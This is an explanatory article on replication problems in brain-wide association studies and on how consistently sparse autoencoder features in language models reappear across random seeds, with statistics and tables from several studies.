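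Replication rates were also low. Marek and colleagues tested whether associations that were significant in one half of the data were also significant in the other half. With fewer than 500 children in each half, about 5% replicated at the 5% significance level. Chance alone would give about 2.5%, because 5% of meaningless correlations would pass the second test and half of those would have the wrong sign. With 1,964 children in each half, the rate was 25%.

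Correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives but makes the exaggeration worse. With 25 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 77,421 connections. Correlations that pass a looser threshold are less exaggerated, but more of them have the wrong sign. Only more people or a larger effect would reduce all of these errors together.

### Nine personality links that disappeared

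One replication attempt illustrates these problems. In 2013, Gao and colleagues reported nine correlations between two personality traits, extraversion and neuroticism, and the brain networks of 71 people scanned at rest. Most of the nine concerned how central a particular region is in the network, measured by how many of the shortest paths between other regions pass through it. Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026), in *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, looked for the same nine correlations in 84 people. None was significant, and seven had the opposite sign from the original.

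The original significance threshold probably explains much of this. Gao and colleagues divided the brain into 90 regions and accepted any result with a *p*-value below 1/90. They tested five network measures in each region for two traits, or 900 combinations, so chance alone would produce about 10 significant results.

Jajcay and colleagues applied the same threshold to their own data and found a few significant links between these two traits and individual regions, all different from the original ones. They then ran 1,350 tests on three other personality traits, and 15 were significant, exactly one in 90. No link for any of the five traits remained significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The lowest *p*-value in the original study, 0.0005, would also have failed this correction, since 900 tests require a value below about 0.00006.

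The new study had 75% to 95% power to detect the links if the original correlations, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 in size, were accurate, so it is good evidence against links that strong. But correlations that passed a threshold in 71 people are likely to be exaggerated. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study of 84 people would have about an 8% chance of detecting it at the original threshold. Jajcay and colleagues accept that subtler links may exist. They also used a different personality questionnaire from the original, which could explain some of the disagreement.

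Larger samples have so far not revealed a link between personality and brain anatomy. *From big associations to big practices* (2025) cites a study of 1,107 people that found no significant relationship between the five main personality traits and several measures of brain structure.

Small samples are still normal. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies published in 2024 that linked psychological differences to brain measures. The median sample was 101 people, or 80 in the 399 studies that seem to have collected new data. Only two of those 399 had enough people to detect a correlation of 0.10 with 80% power. Yet 96% of the 515 reported at least one significant association.

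That 96% can't be compared directly with the power for one test, because most studies run many tests and need only one to succeed. The preregistered studies are more informative, but there were only 26. Twelve of them found a significant association that they had predicted, in the predicted direction.

### Weak effects or noisy measurements?

A correlation can be small because the brain and the trait are barely related, or because noisy measurements hide a stronger relationship. Better scans would solve only the second problem.

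Measurement noise can greatly increase the number of people a study needs. In the earlier example, unreliable measurement made a true correlation of 0.30 appear as 0.17, and the table above shows that this raises the number of people needed from 85 to 270.

Marek and colleagues concluded that measurement noise explains only a small part of the problem in BWAS. Their main measures of behaviour were very reliable, at 0.90 for cognitive ability and 0.94 for psychiatric symptoms, and the reliability of cortical thickness was above 0.96. At these reliabilities, perfect measurement would raise a correlation of 0.06 between thickness and cognitive ability to only about 0.065, so the two are weakly related however well they are measured.

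Connectivity has more room for improvement. Its reliability in the ABCD data was 0.48, so by the standard correction, a correlation of 0.06 with cognitive ability would rise to about 0.09 with perfect measurement. A single planned test would then need about 940 people instead of 2,200. If reliability is closer to 0.29, the average per connection in an earlier meta-analysis, the corrected correlation is about 0.12 and the test would need about 570 people. These reductions are worthwhile, but the underlying relationship is still weak and perfect measurement isn't achievable.

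Comparing datasets with longer and shorter scans is another check. Marek and colleagues matched the three datasets at 900 people each and correlated connectivity with cognitive ability. The top 1% of correlations began at 0.12 in the Human Connectome Project, where people spent an hour in the scanner, and at 0.09 in UK Biobank, where they spent six minutes. They describe these distributions as similar. But with 900 people, chance alone would put that cut-off at almost 0.09, so sampling noise could easily hide a real advantage of the longer scans. The cortical thickness results are much stronger evidence that the effects themselves are small.

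### Can whole-brain prediction manage with fewer people?

The correlations so far have each involved a single brain measure. Multivariate models, like the pain signature, combine many measures and usually do better. For crystallised intelligence, which covers learned knowledge such as vocabulary, Marek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between predicted and actual scores in new children, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection.

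Multivariate models also exaggerate associations. With so many brain measures, a model can fit chance patterns in its training sample along with real ones. Marek and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.46 in the training sample and 0.17 in new people, and concluded that multivariate studies need thousands of participants too.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that the 0.46 was not a valid estimate. Even after they shuffled the scores in Human Connectome Project data, leaving nothing to predict, a fitted model reached a correlation of about 0.5 with its own training data. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which researchers divide the sample into parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the part they left out, and repeat this until they have tested every part. When Spisak and colleagues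 did this, the exaggeration disappeared on average.

Spisak and colleagues then calculated how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of replicating, using Human Connectome Project data to predict age and five cognitive scores. Fewer than 500 people were enough for three of the six measures with the original team's algorithm, and between 75 and 500 were enough for five with a different one. The exception was a test of inhibition known for its low reliability. They also point out that any model explaining 1% of the variance in a trait needs about 800 people to replicate, and one explaining 2% needs about 400. They warn against generalising from a few variables in one high-quality dataset of young adults.

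Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) replied to the critique by Spisak and colleagues by running the same code on the ABCD children, a more diverse group from 21 sites. They tried 64 combinations of brain measure and trait. With 1,000 children to train each model and another 1,000 to test it, 31% of the combinations replicated. With 500 for training, 14% did, and with 75, none did. Overall cognitive ability, the strongest case, replicated with 200 children for training and 200 for testing, but the predictions were about 40% less accurate than in the Human Connectome Project.

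The reply also points out that the original test of replication was how well a model predicts new people, and cross-validation does not change that. It only gives a more realistic estimate beforehand, and researchers can still undermine it by trying many models and keeping the best. In a competition to identify autism from brain scans, cross-validated results kept improving as the teams spent more time with the data, but the models with the best cross-validated scores did worse on data the organisers had held back.

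A multivariate model also predicts less accurately when it is trained on few people. Averaging many small studies can recover the correct correlation for a single connection if researchers publish all the results, but it can't recover the accuracy a multivariate model would have had with more training data. When Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues simulated 1,000 small studies, the average accuracy was still too low.

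Both sides agree that the required sample size depends on the effect size, and that a minority of strong effects replicate in a few hundred people. They disagree about how much the remaining effects matter. Spisak and colleagues want researchers to look for large effects in smaller studies and confirm them in larger ones. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues reply that this approach limits the field mostly to broad cognitive ability and leaves out mental health, where the associations are weaker.

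*On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025) supports the first view. It used scans of the brain's wiring to predict 58 traits and states, and the predictions replicated for 21 of them with training samples of up to 425 people. The success rate was 50% for stable traits but 19% for measures that change from day to day. Models that needed more than 400 people to replicate explained less than 2% of the variance, and the paper argues that they have little practical use.

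That is a reasonable argument against using these models to make predictions about individual patients. It is a weaker argument against basic research, where a small effect can still help researchers understand how a disorder develops. Geneticists faced a similar problem when early studies of single genes and psychiatric traits failed to replicate. Marek and colleagues note that geneticists responded with samples that now run into the millions.

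### Choosing participants and scan lengths

Members of the original team also contributed to two later studies of how to get more information from each participant. One of them, *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024), starts from the fact that a correlation depends on how much the trait varies in the sample. If the relationship is weak and roughly linear, doubling the variance of the trait multiplies the correlation by about 1.4, which halves the number of people the study needs. Researchers can increase the variance by giving many people a cheap questionnaire or test, then scanning mostly those with high or low scores.

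Kang and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the relationship between age and total grey matter volume in samples drawn from UK Biobank. A sample with many people at both ends of the age range and few in the middle gave a standardised effect 60% larger than a sample with a bell-shaped spread of ages. It needed fewer than 100 people to reach 80% replicability, while the bell-shaped sample needed about 200.

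Age has an unusually strong effect on the brain, so the ABCD data were a better test. Kang and colleagues used them to study cognition, psychiatric symptoms and physical measures such as birth weight. Choosing children with more extreme scores increased the effect for 72% of the associations. For more than half of them, the effect grew at least 1.4-fold and the required sample shrank by a factor of at least 1.8.

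Sampling people with extreme scores does not make the underlying relationship any stronger. The resulting correlation overstates the one in the general population, though Kang and colleagues point out that weighting the data can correct for this. The method can also miss relationships that aren't a straight line. If people with middling scores differ from those at both ends, a study that scans few of them may miss that difference.

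Scanning people more than once can help much more, but it can also be counterproductive. Kang and colleagues combined 63 studies with 77,695 scans. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, they found that the average standardised effect of age on grey matter was 0.39 in studies that followed people over time and 0.08 in studies that scanned each person once. Their index is half of Cohen's *d*, the more familiar measure. In a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, adding a second scan per person increased the effect by 156%, and further scans added little.

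In the ABCD data, however, including repeat scans often reduced the effect for brain structure. A child's score on a cognitive test may drop after a bad night's sleep without her grey matter shrinking. The usual statistical models assume that differences between children and changes within one child have the same relationship to the brain, so they average a real association between children with almost no association within them. Kang and colleagues recommend estimating the two separately. This avoids most of the reduction, but the between-child effect is then about the same as in a study that scanned each child once.

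Researchers can also choose how long to scan each person. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) used nine sets of resting and task scans to see how prediction accuracy depends on the number of people and the minutes of scanning per person. For scans of up to about 20 minutes, doubling either had a similar effect. Beyond that, adding people improved accuracy more than lengthening the scans.

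This is because, in their mathematical model, part of the prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* and another part in proportion to 1/(*N* × *T*). Longer scans reduce only the second part, which soon becomes the smaller of the two. For example, a model trained on 200 people with 14-minute scans predicted general cognitive ability with an accuracy of 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised this to 0.45. Lengthening the scans of the 200 people to 58 minutes raised it to only 0.40, although this took slightly more total scanning.

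Longer scans can still be more cost-effective, because each new participant costs money before entering the scanner. If recruiting and testing a person costs $500 and scanning costs $500 an hour, $1 million would pay for about 1,710 people with 10-minute scans or about 1,270 with 34.5-minute scans. Ooi and colleagues calculate that 34.5-minute scans give the most accurate predictions for that budget. Across all the scenarios they considered, 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective on average and saved 22% compared with 10-minute scans.

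Small samples are still inadequate. With 30-minute scans, Ooi and colleagues estimate that researchers need about 900 people to reach 80% of the highest accuracy their data could give, and about 2,500 to reach 90%. Even that highest accuracy is modest for most traits.

### Where small samples are enough

The need for thousands of people applies to claims that people who differ slightly in a trait also differ slightly in a brain measure, when those claims rest on a single comparison across people. Most established findings in human brain imaging are of other kinds, and Marek and colleagues say that small studies remain essential for those.

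For example, if a task raises the signal in a region by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, about 15 people are enough to detect this group activation with 80% power. Marek and colleagues found that averaging 25 people gives an accurate picture of how the typical brain organises its networks. Corr and Mobbs (2023), in *an emerging field with bright prospects*, quote Rosenberg and Finn's similar point that some of the best-replicated findings in the field, such as those on face recognition, came from small groups doing carefully designed tasks.

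Small samples can also be enough when researchers measure changes within a person. Comparing someone's brain before and after taking a drug cancels out the stable differences between people, which a BWAS depends on but which would only add noise here. The drug may also produce a much larger change than the ordinary variation between healthy people. Brain stimulation, surgery, and lesions may have large effects too, and damage to a particular area can cause an obvious loss of function. For rare conditions, these are often the only practical designs, since there may not be thousands of patients to scan.

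Spisak and colleagues note that as few as 20 people were enough to train a model such as the pain signature, which then showed a very large within-person effect (a standardised difference of 2.3) in more than 600 people from 20 other studies. Determining the exact weight of each brain area in the model would take many more people, but the prediction works without that precision.

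## How many SAE features reappear under a new random seed?

A brain-wide association study can fail to replicate because the second team scanned different people. SAE researchers can rule out the equivalent problem by training two SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, and changing only the seed that sets the starting weights. Many of the features still differ between the two SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this instability among the failure modes of SAEs.

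### Matching the features of two SAEs

The features in an SAE have an arbitrary order, so researchers match features across two SAEs by the direction of their decoder vectors, encoder vectors or both. They compute the cosine similarity between every feature in the first SAE and every feature in the second, which takes about a billion comparisons when each SAE has 32,768 features.

The next step is to match features between the two SAEs. The simplest rule is nearest neighbour, which pairs each feature in the first SAE with the feature in the second that has the highest cosine similarity to it. Several features can end up with the same match. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In the made-up example below, the first SAE has features A1 and A2, and the second has B1 and B2.

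| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and both pairs pass the usual threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, so it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 (total 1.15) rather than A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (total 1.10). A2's similarity to B2 is only 0.20, so A2 doesn't count as found again.

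Cases like this seem to be rare in real SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from nearest neighbour to Hungarian matching, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978.

The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched features can still differ noticeably. But the threshold is far above chance. Activations in GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, and in a space that size the best match for a random direction among 32,768 other random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15.

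SAE features aren't spread out at random, though, and crowded regions could produce accidental matches. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for this by rotating one dictionary as a whole, which keeps the arrangement of its features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair then reached 0.7. They also found that genuine matches are active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for a feature and its second-best match.

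### Two SAEs, then nine

Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would find the one correct list of a model's features, which might let them check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether SAEs find a single list. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on activations from the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using 8 billion tokens of text. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

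They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. By this strict rule, the first two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The cosines formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated pairs, so the exact threshold matters less here than it might seem.

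Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. The model, the training text and the dictionary size all changed, so we can't tell which of them lowered the figure. An EleutherAI blog post on the same kind of experiment, also with TopK SAEs and an identical data order, reports about 53%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M from new seeds. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each SAE, only about 1% (0.58 to the eighth power) would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, and many have very little chance.

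The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added more SAEs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero. This suggests some features would have no counterpart however many SAEs one trained, although nine SAEs are too few to estimate the number of such features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't provide a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

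### Features that only one SAE finds

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that many of the features without a counterpart, which they called "orphans" in the preprint, make sense. Their failure to reappear would matter less if they were meaningless.

To test this, they had a language model write a short explanation of each feature from 40 examples. They then gave the model the explanation and 200 passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to identify the ones that did. Guessing would score 0.50. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.80.

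Features found in more of the SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant share of those found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these was active on definite articles and other words common in legal and formal writing, and its explanation scored 0.91. The feature matched with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.27 to it and a vague explanation about punctuation and short connecting words, which scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for the contrast in scores, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a researcher who trained only the second SAE could have missed a feature that is easy to describe.

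However, Heap et al. (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high explanation scores do not guarantee that an SAE has found features the model computes with. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and found that explanations could still score highly, even though the share of stable features collapsed.

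The comparison with a random model is called a dead-salmon control, after an fMRI demonstration in which a dead fish appeared to show brain activity until the researchers corrected for multiple tests. A good explanation of an orphan feature shows that its activity has a recognisable pattern, but not that the pattern reflects anything the model learned. Reappearance across seeds is a useful second test because the random model fails it.

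### Reappearance rates from 96 SAEs

A handful of SAEs can show roughly what share of features reappear, but give only a crude estimate of how often any particular feature does. With 96 SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues can estimate each feature's reappearance rate to within about 10 percentage points.

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens, using residual stream activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the 95 other SAEs (91 or more) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5% (four or fewer).

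By these definitions, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, which means that the features in between must have averaged roughly 0.6. (Another table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what looks like the same setting, so a difference of a few points between two experiments may not mean much.)

Other models and layers gave quite different results. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, between 48% and 68% of features were stable and no more than about 4% were unstable, depending on layer and dictionary size. The worst case was layer 7 of Pythia 160M with 65,536 features, where 32% were stable and 47% were unstable.

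### Which SAEs are more repeatable?

Allowing more features to be active at once (a larger *k*) tends to make a TopK SAE less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found that raising *k* lowered the share of features that two SAEs have in common. In GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, raising *k* from 32 to 80 reduced the share of stable features from 62% to 50%.

Lim and colleagues tested larger values of *k* on Pythia 70M, with three seeds at each value. They call a feature stable if it has a match in both of the other SAEs. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable at *k* = 64 and 56% at *k* = 128, but only 3% at *k* = 256. At that largest value, only 21% of features were active at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens of test text, and even among those, only about 16% were stable.

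The sparsity rule also affects how many features reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE designs on GPT-2 with the dictionary size fixed at 16,384, and the table shows some of their results. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, so higher is better.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
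|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Its results were almost identical to TopK's. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several limits at once. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero.

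The older ReLU design was by far the most repeatable, but it reconstructed the activations less well. Weaker reconstruction doesn't fully explain its stability, because ReLU still had more stable features than TopK (76% against 62%) when the two explained about the same share of the variance. However, ReLU needed 91 active features to reach that level, while TopK needed 32. JumpReLU offered a better compromise. It explained as much variance as TopK with 80 active features, used only slightly more active features, and had a third as many unstable features.

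Paulo and Belrose report that earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features shared between seeds. The studies they cite include *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). They point out that the earlier SAEs used ReLU and had fewer features. The results at a fixed dictionary size suggest that ReLU was an important reason for the higher overlap.

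But a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty don't guarantee repeatable features. Braun and colleagues used both when training SAEs to preserve the model's final output instead of its activations at one layer, and they report that the features were not robust across random seeds.

Longer training helps up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more slowly over time. The unstable share was already about 10% after a billion tokens, so training for ten times as long lowered it by only about two percentage points.

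The evidence on how dictionary size affects stability is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less across seeds. In the Gerasimov data, going from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2.

### Good reconstruction comes before repeatable features

An SAE could reach its best reconstruction long before its features stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. The table gives their results for Gemma-2 2B.

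| Training tokens | BatchTopK features shared with the reference | ReLU features shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The reconstruction score measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's output replaces its activations. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as it does with the original activations, and 0 means that it does no better than if they had all been set to zero. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens shared almost none of the reference's features, but on average they scored only 0.007 below those trained on 500 million.

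Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if the amounts are large enough. The proof assumes that only one set of features, ignoring order, minimises the loss, and that training finds it. If several sets reconstruct the activations equally well, more data need not make the SAEs converge.

The two dictionaries were related despite the 2% figure. Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the features. The average cosine between matched decoder vectors was 0.45, so many features had a recognisable counterpart that pointed in a rather different direction.

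Part of that resemblance probably comes from shared starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries (numbers 2782 and 1507). With independent starting weights and at least 16,000 features per dictionary, a matched pair would share a position less than once in 16,000 pairs. The SAEs therefore very likely started from the same seed. If so, the experiment shows the effect of more data but doesn't test the effect of changing the seed, and SAEs from different seeds would probably share fewer features.

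Anyone comparing published SAEs could make the same mistake. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. Another team had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

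The main figures look as if they belong on one scale, but each study counts something different.

| Study | Vectors compared | Where a feature must have a match | Features that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Encoder and decoder | One other SAE | 42% on Pythia 160M, 30% on Llama 3 8B |
| Lim and colleagues | Decoder | Both of two other SAEs | 64% on Pythia 70M at *k* = 64 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Decoder | At least 91 of 95 other SAEs | 52% on GPT-2 at *k* = 64 |
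| Ghosh and colleagues | Encoder and decoder | A reference SAE trained on more data | 2% to 29% on Gemma-2 2B (BatchTopK) |

Whether a feature counts as stable depends heavily on how many other SAEs it is compared with. Suppose a feature has a reappearance rate of 0.8. The chance that it has a match in both of two other SAEs is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. To count as stable among 95 others, it would need at least 91 matches when the expected number is 76, and the binomial probability of that is about 1 in 100,000. The next table gives the chance of qualifying under each rule, assuming the seeds are independent.

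| Reappearance rate | A match in one other SAE | Matches in both of two | Matches in at least 91 of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | Practically 0% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 64% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 81% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | Over 99% |

The rule alone can therefore change the reported share of features that reappear in a single set of SAEs. The average reappearance rate in the main GPT-2 experiment was about 0.75, so a researcher who trained only two of those SAEs would have reported that about 75% of features were shared. With all 96 SAEs and the stricter rule, the figure is 52%. The 75% is the fairer figure to compare with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, so the gap between the two studies is larger than the 52% suggests. Some of that gap may come from the requirement that encoder vectors match too, and some from the different models, layers and SAE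 settings.

By the same arithmetic, a feature with a reappearance rate of 0.2 would have no match in either of two other SAEs 64% of the time, so Lim and colleagues would usually label it unstable. It would almost never meet Gerasimov and colleagues' definition of unstable.

The share of features that reappear also depends on the cosine threshold, especially when the SAEs have had little training. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens from Qwen3-8B, Ghosh and colleagues found that 73% of features were shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher threshold lowered the stable share for every SAE type they tested, but ReLU with L1 was always the most stable. Rankings of SAE designs within one study may therefore be more trustworthy than the percentages.

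The share of features counted as stable also depends on which features are left out. Lim and colleagues report that 64% of all features were stable at *k* = 64. For their prediction model, they dropped rarely active features and those with a match in only one of the two other SAEs, and 76% of the remaining features were stable.

Song and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency and measure it in a standard way, which they say would allow fair comparisons between methods and encourage the development of SAEs with more reliable features. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which matches the features of two SAE runs one-to-one and averages the cosine similarity of the matched pairs. A value near 1 means that the two runs produced almost the same dictionary. They also propose a version for synthetic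 data, where the true features are known, to check whether SAEs that agree with each other have also found those features.

PW-MCC needs no threshold, but it is an average and can hide important differences. Suppose half the features in one dictionary match perfectly and the other half have a cosine of 0.2, while every feature in a second dictionary has a cosine of 0.6. Both dictionaries average 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.7, the first shares half its features and the second shares none.

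Reporting several measures for the same SAEs avoids most of this confusion. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine is above 0.7, and the share that passes the strict encoder-and-decoder rule. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports the mean and median cosine along with the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

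Even with the same measure, most of these tests are easier than a full replication. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained their SAEs on identical data in the same order. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes features easier to match. A researcher who trained a new SAE on a fresh sample of text would change both the data and the seed, and should expect to recover fewer of the original features.

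## Why do some features fail to reappear, and can training fix it?

The conditions in the convergence proof by Ghosh and colleagues suggest three reasons why features fail to reappear: too little data, training that misses the best features, and several equally good sets of features. More data will fix only the first.

### Too little data, poor training or several right answers

Lack of data is only part of the problem, since the share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off near 8% even with 10 billion training tokens.

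Training may also get stuck in a local optimum, a dictionary that no small change would improve, although a very different one might be better. The loss of an SAE has many local optima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. It is hard to demonstrate that training got stuck on a language model because nobody knows what the best dictionary is.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, avoided this difficulty by making synthetic data from 100 known features, each a random direction in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. Such data almost certainly has only one correct dictionary, apart from the order of its features. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs from ten seeds and matched the learned features one-to-one with the true ones. The average cosine similarity between learned and true features was only 0.48.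 A different training method, described below, reached 0.81 with less than a third of the reconstruction error, so ordinary training had missed a much better dictionary.

The ordinary SAEs also matched one another (0.57) more closely than they matched the ground truth (0.48). Unrelated errors would have produced the opposite pattern, so the SAEs must have shared some errors. A feature can therefore reappear across seeds and still be wrong.

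The last possibility is that several dictionaries are equally good. Suppose some activations lie in a plane and spread evenly in every direction. One SAE has three features in this plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Another has the same three rotated by 60°, to 60°, 180° and 300°.

Each set can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two active features. To rebuild a point one unit out at 60°, the first SAE activates its 0° and 120° features at a strength of 1 each, while the second uses only its 60° feature. For a point at 0°, the first SAE uses one feature and the second uses two. Neither set is better on average. Yet every feature is 60° away from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, which is below the usual matching threshold of 0.7, so the two SAEs share no features even though they cover the same plane.

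The two SAEs tie only because the activations are evenly spread. If the activations clustered around 0°, 120° and 240°, the first SAE could reconstruct most of them with one feature each, which would give it a lower loss when the loss rewards sparsity. A 60° rotation is also the worst case. After a random rotation, the three features would still pass the threshold about three times in four. In subspaces with more dimensions, features from different SAEs can point further apart.

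### What unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues studied whether features that fail to reappear are noise or alternative descriptions of this kind. They compared the stable features of their GPT-2 SAEs (found in at least 95% of the other seeds) with the unstable ones (found in at most 5%).

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Tokens on which the average feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
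| Explanations that contain "substring" | 11% | 39% |
| Explanations that contain "phrase" | 32% | 4% |
| Dimensions effectively used, out of 768 | about 620 | about 500 |

At these rates, about 38 of the 64 features active on a typical token are stable and only about 3 are unstable. The other 23 or so fall in between.

Unstable features mostly respond to spelling and other surface details. Their explanations typically mention words that start with "Tor" or "wr", whereas stable features respond to things like reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The difference is so regular that GPT-5, after seeing 100 labelled examples, correctly classified 88 of another 100 from the explanations alone.

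Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the features matter by setting randomly chosen ones to zero. They measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from that reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features worsened both measures far more than removing the unstable ones, which made little difference. Based on the rates in the table, four unstable features are together active about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, so rarity doesn't explain the result. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter a great deal in some unusual situation.

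The directions of the unstable features support the idea of a shared subspace. They span fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable features, though 500 dimensions is still far more than the two in a plane. The main directions among one SAE's unstable features also account for a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions do. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because 500 random dimensions out of 768 would capture about 65% of the variance in any other set of directions.

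In a second, more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its picks that are right, was about 0.7. The individual features change with the seed, but they come from the same region of activation space.

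To check that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 nearly every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The region those features spanned was more similar across seeds than it would be by chance.

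Turning within the plane can't fully explain such a low rate. If just four features were evenly spaced around the plane, every direction in it would be within 45° of one of them, which is close enough to count as a match. Many of the learned features must therefore point partly out of the plane or bunch together in one part of it.

The data also contained the information needed to find the 20 true features. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by subtracting the features the SAE had identified correctly from the activations and clustering what was left. This works only as a diagnostic, because it requires knowing the number of true features, but it suggests that the SAEs missed structure that a better method might find.

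Gerasimov and colleagues say that the subspace explanation describes one mechanism that can produce unstable features, and that they haven't shown it produces all the unstable features in real models. Which features count as stable or unstable also depends on their choice of cut-offs.

### The same tests on an untrained network

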